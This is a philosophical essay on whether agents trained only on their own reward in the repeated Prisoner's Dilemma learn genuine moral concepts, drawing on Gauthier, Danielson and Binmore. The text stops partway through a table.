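# Whether cooperation concepts learned from self-interest count as moral concepts

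## The question and the ideas it depends on

A payoff-trained agent is a program trained only on its own reward. When two such agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of cooperation between self-interested parties, they sometimes learn reciprocity, where each cooperates only with a partner who cooperates. To do this, an agent has to tell partners and outcomes apart, and it may come to use cooperation concepts, which are internal categories such as "partner who cheated" or "fair share". People have concepts with the same names and count them as moral concepts, the concepts of right, wrong, fairness and obligation. Philosophers have long argued about whether self-interest could produce morality in people. Payoff-trained agents raise the same issue in systems that researchers can build and test. The question is whether the concepts these agents learn are moral concepts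 or only good strategy.

### When cooperation pays

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. Let the payoffs be 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the agent's own payoff first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the partner defects, it gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better either way, and the partner faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone.

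Repetition changes this, because a player can now respond to what the other did earlier. Let δ be the probability, after each round, that the two will play another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that treating δ as a discount on later payoffs instead makes little mathematical difference, so the term "discount factor" is used here for both. A payoff of x in every round is then worth x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1 − δ).

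Suppose the partner retaliates permanently, cooperating until the agent defects once and always defecting after that. Steady cooperation against this partner is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which holds when δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Tit-for-tat is a milder partner. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. Permanent defection earns the same against tit-for-tat as against permanent retaliation, so a discount factor of 1/2 is enough to deter it. But the agent can also defect, cooperate through the retaliation so that the partner returns to cooperating, and then defect again. This earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation does at least as well only when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, which requires δ to be at least 2/3.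 At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5, permanent defection 6.5 and alternation about 7.8, so a self-interested agent would always cooperate with a partner that retaliates permanently but would defect against tit-for-tat every second round.

This arithmetic uses no premise about fairness. It shows only when cooperating is a best reply to a partner who already reciprocates. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however long the game continues. The folk theorem shows that, for any given share of rounds, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in that share. But if both players know which round will be the last, the standard argument for cooperation fails. They will defect in the last round, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

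Even punishing cheats is not always good strategy. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident and the other retaliates, the pair falls into alternating defections, and the retaliator gets the same 5, 0, 5, 0 as the cheat above. With δ over 2/3, it would have done better to let the slip pass. This is why game theorists say that tit-for-tat is an equilibrium with itself but not, in general, a "subgame-perfect" one, which would require each strategy to remain a best reply after any history of play. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton made the stronger claim that tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable, but "equilibrium" is the safer word because researchers have made different claims about its stability, as Bendor and Swistak (1995) note in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*.

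### How reward becomes behaviour

Nobody writes tit-for-tat into a payoff-trained agent. In reinforcement learning the agent tries moves, receives a number after each one, and a learning rule makes the moves that led to higher totals more likely in similar situations. Q-learning is about the simplest version. The agent keeps a table with an estimate, for each situation and each possible move, of the total reward to come. In the set-up that Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyse, a situation is just the pair of moves from the previous round. The agent mostly plays the move with the higher estimate, now and then tries the other, and after each round corrects the entry it used:

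new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + δ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Here α sets the size of the correction, and the rule does not include the partner's payoff. Suppose both players cooperated last round, the agent's estimate for cooperating again is 20, δ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. Both cooperate again, and the agent receives 3. The reward plus the discounted value of being in the same situation again is 3 + 18 = 21, so the estimate rises to 20.1. If the partner keeps cooperating, the estimate will climb towards 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, the value of cooperation from the formula above.

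Whether such learners end up cooperating depends on many things besides the payoffs. Bertrand and colleagues prove that two copies of one learner, starting from constant defection with suitably optimistic estimates, can move to a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift (cooperate if both made the same move last time, otherwise defect). Their proof does not carry over to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because under win-stay, lose-shift a defection leads to only one round of mutual defection. The defector gains 2 immediately and loses 2 a round later, so the loss does not outweigh the gain.

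The partner matters as well. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, took a widely used algorithm, PPO, and let it play a copy of itself. The pair settled into mutual defection, with a joint payoff of 2 where 6 was possible. Against a partner that cooperated but retaliated when crossed, the same algorithm learned to cooperate and the joint payoff reached 5.99. (Only the PPO learner is payoff-trained here. The partner's own objective includes an estimate of how its co-player fares.)

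More surprisingly, the pace of learning also affects whether selfish learners come to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates 2,500 selfish learners who all play one another. Each shifts its strategy in the direction that most improves its own payoff. If a player gives up c to cooperate and the other player gains b, a learner benefits from cooperating more when the other's reciprocity exceeds c/b. Reciprocity here means how much more likely the other player is to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after it defects. When all learners adjusted at the same rate, they all ended up always defecting. When the rates varied, the population approached generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and forgives some defections, because the slow learners kept their reciprocity long enough for cooperating with them to become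 worthwhile.

Self-interest sometimes leads learners to reciprocity and sometimes away from it, and the outcome can change even if no one's motives do.

### What reward shapes and what an agent aims at

"Payoff-trained" describes how an agent was trained, and much of the debate goes wrong when people mistake it for a description of the agent's goals.

Biologists make a similar distinction between ultimate and proximate causes. The ultimate cause of a bird feeding its chicks is that birds which fed their chicks left more descendants. The proximate cause is whatever moves the bird now, such as the sight of an open beak. A human parent who sits up with a sick child does so from a similar ultimate cause, but she is thinking about the child, not about her genes.

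The same gap can exist in an artificial agent. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of agent on their own returns in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random, and had to infer its partner's type from the play alone. Both kinds learned to cooperate with other learners, but they choose their moves differently. One kind simulates the game 15 rounds ahead before each move and favours moves with a higher predicted return for itself, so it can fairly be said to aim at its payoff, at least in part. The other is a network that takes in the history of play and outputs a move. Reward forecasts help to adjust the network during training, but the procedure for choosing a move does not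 use them. Something like a payoff calculation might still happen inside the network. Neither its design nor its training on reward settles whether one does, so one would have to examine the network itself.

An agent that does not aim at its own payoff may just be acting from habit, so it would also be a mistake to assume that it aims at fairness or its partner's good.

The agents of Weis and colleagues came to cooperate by trying to extort each other. An agent that adapts to its partner during a game can be extorted, because the partner can play so that cooperating on bad terms is the adapter's best reply. When two agents both try this, the pressure pushes both towards cooperating, though in a separate test of this step, some pairs of the network-only kind later went back to defecting. When the researchers took away the varied partners, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents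 ended in mutual defection. Mutual extortion is an unflattering origin for a concept of fairness, and philosophers disagree about whether such an origin counts against a concept.

### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether a reciprocating agent "has morality" may want to know whether its behaviour matches what morality requires, whether it has a moral concept, or whether there are any moral facts for such a concept to track. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

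Behaviour that counts as cooperation in the game may be moral or immoral, depending on who else is affected. Two agents that cooperate with each other and punish cheating can look decent to each other but not to outsiders. For example, pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high by rewarding and punishing one another, which is reciprocity from the sellers' point of view but collusion from the customers'. Bertrand and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where adopting such software raised profit margins only when several competitors used it.

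Behaviour alone does not show whether an agent has a moral concept. A vending machine gives correct change without any concept of honesty, and a swindler may understand that he is swindling. There is no agreement on what makes a learned category a moral concept, and proposed criteria range from the behaviour it guides to the agent's reasons for acting.

The existence of moral concepts does not imply that there are moral facts. Chemists once reasoned competently with the concept of phlogiston, a substance supposedly released when things burn, but phlogiston does not exist. Similarly, someone might hold that people and even some machines have genuine moral concepts, but that nothing in the world corresponds to them.

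Philosophers call this last topic metaethics, and the debate uses several of its terms. Moral naturalism is the view that there are moral facts and that they are natural facts, open to empirical study. Non-naturalist realism is the view that there are moral facts but that they are a kind of their own, neither natural nor supernatural. Anti-realism is the view that there are no moral facts of the sort realists believe in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), some who reject realism think moral claims do not purport to state facts (non-cognitivists), while others think they do but are never true (error theorists).

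That entry counts anyone as a moral realist who thinks that moral claims purport to state facts and that some of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) also requires that these facts be stance-independent, meaning that they don't depend on any agent's beliefs or attitudes. A theory on which fairness is whatever rational bargainers would agree to can therefore be realist under the first definition and anti-realist under the second.

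### The rival answers

The philosopher David Gauthier holds that cooperation is moral when it constrains the pursuit of advantage, even if the constraint is worth accepting because it is advantageous. The economist and game theorist Ken Binmore holds that self-interested players use norms of fairness to settle on one of many possible equilibria, and that morality needs no deeper foundation. Philosophers such as Immanuel Kant and H. A. Prichard deny that advantage can ground morality, since doing the right thing because it is advantageous differs from doing it because it is right. Evolutionary debunkers such as Richard Joyce and Sharon Street argue that if selection for cooperation explains our moral beliefs without appeal to moral truth, those beliefs lose their support. Moral naturalists such as Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser start from the same history of cooperation but conclude that some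 facts about what makes cooperation work are moral facts, so a creature that has learned to track them has learned something about morality.

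## Gauthier: cooperation is moral when it constrains the pursuit of advantage

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) takes up a question from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*. Hobbes imagined a "Foole" who grants that people make agreements and call it injustice to break them, but who asks why anyone should keep an agreement when breaking it would serve him better. Hobbes relied on a sovereign strong enough to punish cheats, but Gauthier wants an answer that works without one. He argues that a rational person can see, from self-interest alone, that it is better to be someone who keeps fair agreements than someone who keeps them only when it benefits them.

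Gauthier assumes as little as he can. He takes rationality to mean fulfilling one's own considered preferences, whatever they are, and supposes for the sake of argument that people take no interest in one another's welfare. He doesn't think real people are like this, but if he can justify morality even to people who are, the justification will not depend on sympathy, which some people lack. His view is a form of contractarianism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the theory that moral norms get their force from the idea of mutual agreement.

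Gauthier takes from tradition the idea that morality is a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. This seems to contradict his definition of rationality as the pursuit of one's own preferences. He uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to resolve the apparent contradiction, since both players would gain if each could count on the other to hold back. Wanting to do well for oneself is therefore a reason to want to be the kind of agent that can restrain that desire.

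### Two kinds of maximizer

Gauthier's straightforward maximizer always picks the act with the highest expected payoff for herself. His constrained maximizer cooperates with agents who share her disposition, even when defecting would have a higher expected payoff, as long as the terms are roughly fair and she expects to do better than if nobody cooperated. She is not an altruist, and with everyone else she acts as a straightforward maximizer would, to avoid being exploited by defectors.

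Suppose two such agents play a single round with the payoffs used earlier, and each knows the other's disposition. Two constrained maximizers get 3 each. Any other pairing ends in mutual defection and 1 each, because a constrained maximizer defects when she sees that she is facing a straightforward one. A constrained maximizer with a cooperating partner could take 5 by defecting, but her partner cooperates only because she is disposed not to. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, says that her disposition benefits her in her opportunities to choose and not in the choices themselves.

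This argument depends on people being able to judge one another's dispositions. If dispositions were transparent, straightforward maximizers would never find anyone to exploit, so constraint would clearly be advantageous. Constraint would be foolish if dispositions were opaque, because cheats would pass for cooperators. Gauthier takes real people to be "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but without certainty. Whether constraint is advantageous then depends on how accurate those judgments are.

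### When constraint pays

With the payoffs rescaled, exploiting a cooperator yields 1, mutual cooperation yields u″, mutual defection yields u′, and being exploited yields 0, where u′ < u″. The share of constrained maximizers in the population is r, and p is the chance that two of them recognise each other when they meet. The chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a constrained one and gets exploited is q.

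A constrained maximizer can always expect u′ as a base. With probability rp she meets and recognises a fellow cooperator and gains u″ − u′ on top. With probability (1 − r)q she falls for a cheat and loses the u′ she would have had. Her expected payoff is

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

A straightforward maximizer also gets u′, except when he manages to exploit a constrained maximizer, which happens with probability rq and brings him 1:

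u′ + rq(1 − u′)

Set the first greater than the second, cancel the u′, and divide through by rq(u″ − u′). Constraint pays when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]

The first term on the right is the gain from exploiting someone relative to the gain from cooperating. The second is the loss from mistaking cheats for cooperators, which has more weight when constrained maximizers are rarer.

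Suppose u′ is 1/3, u″ is 2/3 and half the population are constrained maximizers. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1, so p/q must exceed 3. If constrained maximizers recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and are exploited by cheats 20 per cent of the time, they can expect 0.433 and the cheats 0.400. If they are exploited 30 per cent of the time instead, the cheats do better, expecting 0.433 against 0.417.

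The make-up of the population matters as much as skill in judging character. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, constraint is advantageous only if more than a third of the population already practises it. If only one agent in ten is constrained, p/q must exceed 11. Gauthier claims only that constrained maximizers do better where there are enough of them and they can identify one another reasonably well, and that a population of them would be stable, much as the biologist Robert Trivers had argued for populations of animals that return favours. But a population of straightforward maximizers is also stable, and Gauthier's argument gives none of its members a reason to be the first to adopt constraint.

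Since u″ is less than 1, the first term on the right of the formula is always greater than 1, so constraint can be advantageous only if p is greater than q. If an agent can pass for a cooperator as easily as a real cooperator can, it has no self-interested reason to be one. Gauthier seems to accept this. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, cites Gauthier's remark that a purely economic man with the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible in Plato's story, would have no rationale for fairness.

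Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the derivation treats r as given, so it fits a single actor who enters a population of rule-followers whose dispositions are already settled. When two rational actors meet, each has to choose a disposition while the other is also choosing, and Franssen finds that both will settle on constraint only under very demanding assumptions. This is a serious problem for Gauthier, who wanted to say what fully rational people would choose together. It is less of a problem for a learner whose training partners have fixed strategies, because the formula describes that learner's situation. If the partners are also learning, Franssen's objection applies in full.

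### Prudence, constraint and what a learner would have to do

Gauthier counts some of what people ordinarily call reciprocity as moral and some as prudent. An agent might cooperate in a repeated game only because it would lose more from its partner's retaliation than it would gain by defecting. This agent is a straightforward maximizer that looks further ahead. It never passes up an advantage, so by Gauthier's standard its cooperation is prudence.

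McClennen describes a game in which two players announce their moves and each may revise after hearing the other's. A referee carries out the moves once neither player wants to change. Neither can defect alone, because the other would hear of it and switch. A straightforward maximizer therefore cooperates, as does a constrained one, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

Telling constrained maximizers from straightforward ones requires a case where defecting really is advantageous. McClennen notes that both can be expected to play tit-for-tat in a repeated game, but that only the constrained maximizer cooperates in the last round of a finite one, if she expects her partner to be constrained too. With the payoffs used earlier, she gets 3 when she could have had 5, and there is no later round in which to make up the loss. The argument that cooperation unravels backwards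 from a known last round doesn't apply to two constrained maximizers who expect this of each other, because they cooperate in that round.

Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, thinks this line is too severe. He considers reciprocity one of the biological roots of morality and sees no good reason to exclude it from moral discussion, though he grants that modern morality can't be reduced to it. This is a fair objection to how narrowly Gauthier uses the word "moral". But Gauthier can reply that if reciprocity out of fear of retaliation counts as moral, then morality requires nothing that a shrewd egoist wouldn't already do.

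Gauthier classifies agents by their current disposition, not by how they acquired it, so an agent trained on payoffs need not be a straightforward maximizer. What would such an agent have to do to count as a constrained maximizer?

To meet Gauthier's standard, an agent would have to cooperate even when defecting would benefit it more over its whole future, such as in a round it knows is the last, or when it moves second and its partner has already committed. It would have to cooperate only with partners who share this disposition, and defect against those who would exploit it. The terms would have to be close to fair. It would also have to cooperate knowingly, because Gauthier's constrained maximizer keeps to the agreement even though she knows another act would benefit her more.

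That requirement excludes much apparent restraint. Consider a Q-learner, the table-keeping learner described earlier, trained on games whose last round it could not foresee. If it now cooperates in a last round, it does so because it cannot detect that the round is the last. Suppose it is then given a marker for the last round and trained further against a partner that cooperates to the end. No future reward follows a final move, so its estimates for that round will settle at 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. It will learn to defect, which means that ordinary payoff training removes the very conduct Gauthier would count as moral.

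The result changes if the partner can examine the learner's program before the game and refuses to cooperate with any program that would defect in the last round. A learner that still cooperates in the last round then earns 3 on that round, and one that has stopped doing so earns 1. Reward now favours constraint, although defecting would still earn more once the partner's move is fixed. So for agents trained on payoffs, the training environment has to provide translucency, meaning that partners must respond to what the agent is disposed to do. A record of its past moves is a poor substitute, because an agent that would defect in the last round may have cooperated in every earlier one.

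### Fair terms

A constrained maximizer keeps only agreements that are roughly fair, so Gauthier owes an account of fairness, and to avoid going in a circle he has to give one that doesn't draw on moral ideas. The impartiality that he finds in morality has to come from this account as well, because his bargainers know perfectly well who they are and what they can do. (In John Rawls's better-known theory of justice, the parties choose principles without knowing their own place in society.)

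One party may have improved his starting point for bargaining by robbing the others beforehand. Gauthier rules this out with a proviso adapted from John Locke's theory of property. As quoted in *Right Constraints?* (Lehning, 1990), the proviso forbids making others worse off "except where this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own position". Others are made worse off if they fare worse than they would have in one's absence. Someone who finds a stranger in a pit and walks on has failed to help him, which the proviso allows, but someone who pushes him in has made him worse off.

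From that starting point, each party could claim the most it could gain from cooperation without leaving the others worse off. A party's relative concession is the fraction of that maximum it gives up. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, is to choose the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Suppose that Ann could gain at most 10 from a joint project and Bob at most 20, and that each unit Ann gives up brings Bob two. If both gained the same amount, 6⅔, Ann would concede a third of her maximum and Bob two thirds of his. If Ann gains 5 and Bob 10, each concedes half, and any other division would make one of them concede more than half. Because the rule uses only fractions, nobody has to compare a unit of Ann's satisfaction with a unit of Bob's.

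It is doubtful that rational bargainers must settle on this rule. Game theorists have proposed others. The best known, John Nash's, maximizes the product of the parties' gains and in some bargains gives a different outcome. Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, describe this as a general problem for contractarians, who struggle to find principles that are both uniquely rational and morally compelling. The problem also affects artificial agents. Two learners may settle into a stable division that each treats as normal, but if they reached it because one could hold out longer, the division may not be fair in Gauthier's sense.

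### Whether a rational disposition makes the act rational

When p/q is high enough, it is in a person's interest to become a constrained maximizer. Gauthier infers that it is also rational for that person to cooperate when the time comes. He applies the test of maximization to dispositions first, and counts a choice as rational if it comes from a disposition that passes.

MacIntosh thinks the inference fails. Suppose the players move in turn, and the first has cooperated because she could see that the second was constrained. The second player's disposition can no longer benefit him. He can get 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, so his reason for acquiring the disposition is now a reason to get rid of it. Gauthier may say that the disposition is permanent, since nobody would have trusted it otherwise. But this shows only that it was rational to want to be stuck with it. In MacIntosh's phrase,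 such a person has "rationally causally configured oneself to behave irrationally".

He turns this into a dilemma about what a constraining disposition is. It may be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion, that makes the agent cooperate whatever he prefers at the time. Then the agent is constrained, but he isn't acting rationally or even quite voluntarily. Or it may be a new preference for cooperating with others who have the same preference. In the example, this preference would have to be worth more than the 2 units the agent gives up by not defecting. Then he cooperates willingly and rationally, but he is no longer constrained, because cooperating is what he most wants to do. Gauthier described the cooperation as voluntary, rational and constrained, and neither kind of disposition makes it all three.

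MacIntosh prefers the second reading. In his version, a self-interested person has good reason to change what she wants, since the new preference will bring her better partners. After the change, she simply maximizes the satisfaction of her preferences. The new preference protects her from exploitation because it applies only to partners who share it. It has to depend on what the partner prefers, not on what the partner does, or each would wait forever for the other to decide.

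McClennen also wants to do without the idea of acting against one's preferences, but in a different way. His "resolute" agent adopts a plan and, when the time comes to act, prefers the act the plan calls for because it is part of the plan, even though the outcome of defecting, considered by itself, would still look better to her. She maximizes over the acts open to her but not over outcomes taken separately, so McClennen suspects that "constrained maximizer" is a misleading name. He defends such preferences as useful because rational people who know one another to be rational advance their own interests by choosing cooperatively. MacIntosh is unconvinced and asks why the agent should stick to the resolution if she still wants the better outcome more.

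For artificial agents this is a difference in how they are built, though for people it can look like a dispute over how to describe the same honest person. Training might leave an agent with a fixed routine that cooperates with certain partners and overrides the agent's own forecast of what defecting would earn. It might instead produce an agent that ranks outcomes partly by whether it dealt fairly with a fair partner, then picks the highest-ranked one. Both would cooperate on the last round. The second is much closer to what most people mean by a fair person, although in the strict sense nothing constrains it. Gauthier allowed for this second kind of agent. He expected socialization to shape people's feelings so that they would feel guilty about cheating, but he refused to rest his argument on those feelings.

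The objection weakens Gauthier's reply to the Foole more than it weakens his account of what makes cooperation moral. Someone could agree with MacIntosh that no one can prove it rational to cooperate on the last round, and still hold that an agent who cooperates there for the sake of a fair agreement shows more than good strategy.

In 2013 Gauthier replaced constrained maximization with what he calls Pareto-optimization. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because mutual cooperation is better for both. In *A Society of Individuals* (2016) he presents maximization and Pareto-optimization as rival accounts of rationality that conflict in cases like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he sides with the second. On this account cooperating with a cooperator is rational as an act, so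 its rationality no longer has to derive from that of a disposition, which closes MacIntosh's gap.

The Foole accepted only that he should do as well for himself as he could, and in 1986 Gauthier offered to argue from that premise alone. After the change, his argument no longer does this, so it gives someone who could get more for himself no reason he already accepts to care about Pareto-optimality. Pareto-optimality also doesn't rule out exploitation. When one player takes 5 and leaves the other with 0, the outcome is Pareto-optimal because any alternative that helped the victim would leave the exploiter with less. Only the requirement of fairness excludes that outcome.

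### Danielson's reciprocal cooperators

In *Artificial Morality*, the philosopher Peter Danielson (1992) tested Gauthier's idea by building simple agents and entering them in tournaments of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. He agreed with Gauthier that cooperation in repeated games was only selfishness, so his agents met in single encounters. According to Philipps, each program could read the other's strategy before it moved, which makes the agents fully transparent. These should be the best possible conditions for constrained maximization, and it does beat straightforward maximization in them, but Danielson found a strategy that can do better still.

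A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with her, including unconditional cooperators, who cooperate with everybody. Danielson asked what reason she has to cooperate with them. They would cooperate regardless, so she could get 5 by defecting, without penalty. His "reciprocal cooperator" defects against them and cooperates only with agents whose cooperation depends on its own.

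The effect is easy to work out with the payoffs used earlier. Assume perfect mutual reading and equal numbers of four types. Each row below shows what one type earns against each of the others and on average:

| | Unconditional cooperator | Constrained maximizer | Reciprocal cooperator | Straightforward maximizer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
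| **Constrained maximizer** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Straightforward maximizer** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The reciprocal cooperator earns at least as much as the constrained maximizer against every type, and more against unconditional cooperators. If the unconditional cooperators die out, the two do equally well. But in a population of only constrained maximizers, unconditional cooperators can drift back in, because they also earn 3 from everyone there, and reciprocal cooperators can then exploit them again. Gauthier's inequality doesn't cover this possibility, because it compares constraint only with straightforward maximization.

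Philipps illustrates the difference with two merchants, one who always sells at a fair price and another who does so only if the customer bargains for it. Gauthier responded by calling the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson answered that constrained maximizers, by supporting unconditional cooperators, also keep alive the straightforward maximizers who prey on them. Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. He then asks what the policy would mean if the rabbits were people, such as asylum-seekers whom a state got rid of to deprive neo-Nazis of a target. He concludes that the attempt to deduce morality from rationality has failed.

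Most readers will share Gauthier's reaction to the reciprocal cooperator, but it is hard to see how he is entitled to it. The reciprocal cooperator does constrain itself. Every time it meets one of its own kind it passes up 5 and takes 3. If it isn't moral, then constraint on the pursuit of advantage is not enough for morality. Gauthier could appeal to his proviso, since the victim ends with 0 where mutual defection would have left her with 1. But his reason for a self-interested agent to respect the proviso is that people won't willingly keep bargains they were forced into from a worsened position, and unconditional cooperators keep their side whatever anyone does to them. (Partners too weak to retaliate raise a similar problem, which critics press much harder.)

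For an agent trained on payoffs, a category like "partner who will put up with anything" can therefore be as useful as "partner who cheated". Both help it decide when to cooperate, and reward alone gives it no reason to treat a partner's tolerance as a ground for restraint.

In later simulations, reported in *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) had different kinds of reciprocal agents compete in a variety of games. Reciprocity was necessary but not sufficient for the best level of cooperation. Some populations raced towards what he calls the moral high ground, some went through unstable cycles of changing preferences, and some formed hierarchies in which cooperators exploited fellow cooperators.

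In his encyclopedia entry on artificial morality, Danielson says that early writers, including himself in his own book, expected ethics to solve problems that are impossible in game theory, such as cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Later writers, including Binmore, who rejects constrained maximization, expected less and returned to repeated games, where no special disposition is needed to sustain cooperation. But those games have infinitely many equilibria, so Danielson describes the task as selecting among many strategies that are all feasible as moral norms.

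## Binmore: fairness norms select among self-interested equilibria

In *Natural Justice* (2005), Ken Binmore argues that the human sense of fairness evolved because it helps people select one equilibrium out of many, some of which are much better for one party than for another.

### The game of life

Binmore calls all the dealings among people who live together the "game of life". Its rules are the constraints nobody can break, such as the laws of physics and biology. Human laws are not among them, because people break them, and the police and judges who enforce them are players with their own interests. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, infers that nothing outside the game holds people to a bargain. He therefore defines a social contract as the set of common understandings that lets a society's members coordinate on one equilibrium of the game.

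The folk theorem describes how many such equilibria there are. If players are patient, can observe one another and expect to go on meeting, they can sustain in equilibrium any pattern of play that gives each of them more on average than her minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to if she responds as well as she can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, it is 1, the payoff from mutual defection. The proof extends the permanent retaliation described earlier to any such pattern. If a player departs from the pattern, the others hold her to her minimax payoff from then on.

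Some of these patterns look very unfair. For example, one player might cooperate in every round while the other defects in every second round, so that the first averages 1.5 per round and the second 4. If the discount factor is 0.9 and any defection by the exploited player would be met with permanent defection, she still does better by cooperating. The pattern is also efficient, because no other would give her more without giving her partner less. Steady mutual cooperation and the same exploitation with the roles reversed are efficient too, so neither self-interest nor efficiency singles out one of the three.

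Binmore compares the problem to choosing a side of the road to drive on, where it matters only that everyone makes the same choice. In most of life it also matters which choice they make. A leader could decide, but Binmore believes our foraging ancestors had no leaders, so evolution had to supply another way to choose.

### The original position as an evolved habit

Binmore borrows his account of how fairness works from Rawls, who imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they are. Rawls called this standpoint the original position and proposed it for judging institutions. Binmore thinks people already use something like it, usually without noticing, when they share out a popular dish or pass each other in a corridor.

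Binmore traces our use of the original position to food-sharing. A vampire bat that goes about sixty hours without feeding is likely to die, and bats in effect insure one another by regurgitating blood for hungry roostmates, including unrelated ones that have helped them before. Two human foragers who make such a pact don't know which of them will come home with nothing, so each has to weigh a future in which she is lucky against one in which she isn't. The original position also requires imagining being someone else, instead of one's own unlucky future self. Binmore guesses that this ability came from family life, since evolution gives relatives a stake in one another's welfare, and that people later extended it to strangers by treating them as kin.

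To compare the two positions, people need what Binmore calls empathetic preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in a different one. *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* (Ślepowroński, 2025) repeats his example of someone who would rather be Eve wearing a fig leaf, knowing that Eve is modest, than Adam eating an apple, knowing that Adam likes apples. To have this preference, a person must understand what Adam and Eve want but need not care about either of them. Following the economist John Harsanyi, Binmore sums up such preferences as a rate of exchange between one person's gains and another's. He expresses the rate by giving each person a number called a social index, which can be thought of as a weight.

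### Why the contract must police itself

Harsanyi and Rawls both assumed that people would keep any agreement they would have made behind the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi attributed this to moral commitment and Rawls to a natural duty to comply with just institutions. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, dismisses both explanations as wishful thinking. If nobody outside the game can enforce even a real bargain, people cannot be held to an imagined one. A social contract must therefore be self-policing, meaning that each person must find it in her interest to follow both the contract and the procedure that selected it.

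This requirement changes what counts as fair. Suppose Adam and Eve have a surplus of 10 to divide, and their society gives him a weight of 3 and her a weight of 2. If an outside power enforced the result, Binmore argues, they would agree behind the veil to a utilitarian rule, which divides each person's gain by that person's weight and makes the total as large as possible. A unit then counts for a third in Adam's hands and a half in Eve's, so Eve would get all 10. Without an enforcer, Adam could simply refuse once he found out who he was. Binmore allows for this by letting anyone who dislikes the outcome call for the bargaining to begin again. He concludes that the parties would then settle on a different rule:

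Adam's gain ÷ Adam's weight = Eve's gain ÷ Eve's weight

If the weights are 1:1, Adam and Eve get 5 each. If they are 3:2, Adam gets 6 and Eve gets 4, since 6/3 and 4/2 both equal 2. Binmore calls this the egalitarian solution, although with unequal weights the shares are proportional rather than equal. He notes that social psychologists had reached the same formula from experiments on how people divide rewards. Those experiments support the formula, but they don't show whether it evolved from insurance pacts between foragers.

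### What societies share and what varies

Binmore thinks that the procedure is the same in every society because it is part of human biology, and that culture sets the weights. On this view, a society that divides the 10 equally and one that divides it 6/4 are applying the same rule with different weights. He compares this to languages such as French and Japanese, which he thinks share a deep structure.

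Binmore's main evidence comes from societies that still lived purely by hunting and gathering in the twentieth century. In places as far apart as Greenland and the Kalahari, people shared food, especially meat, very equally and tolerated no bosses. They were not especially generous, and some would hoard food in secret if they thought they could get away with it. In some groups, a person could grab food from a neighbour who had too much, as long as the others agreed it was too much. According to Binmore, people followed the norm mostly because others would punish them if they didn't.

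The weights come to reflect power. Binmore argues that people's ideas of what others deserve shift over time until the fair division matches the one that hard bargaining would have produced. He uses Nash's solution, the largest product of gains, to predict the result of hard bargaining. An example from *Natural Justice* that Ślepowroński reproduces makes it possible to work out what this implies. Adam and Eve have to meet at one of ten places. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. Three of the places matter here, with each player's gain over not meeting in brackets:

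| Place | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
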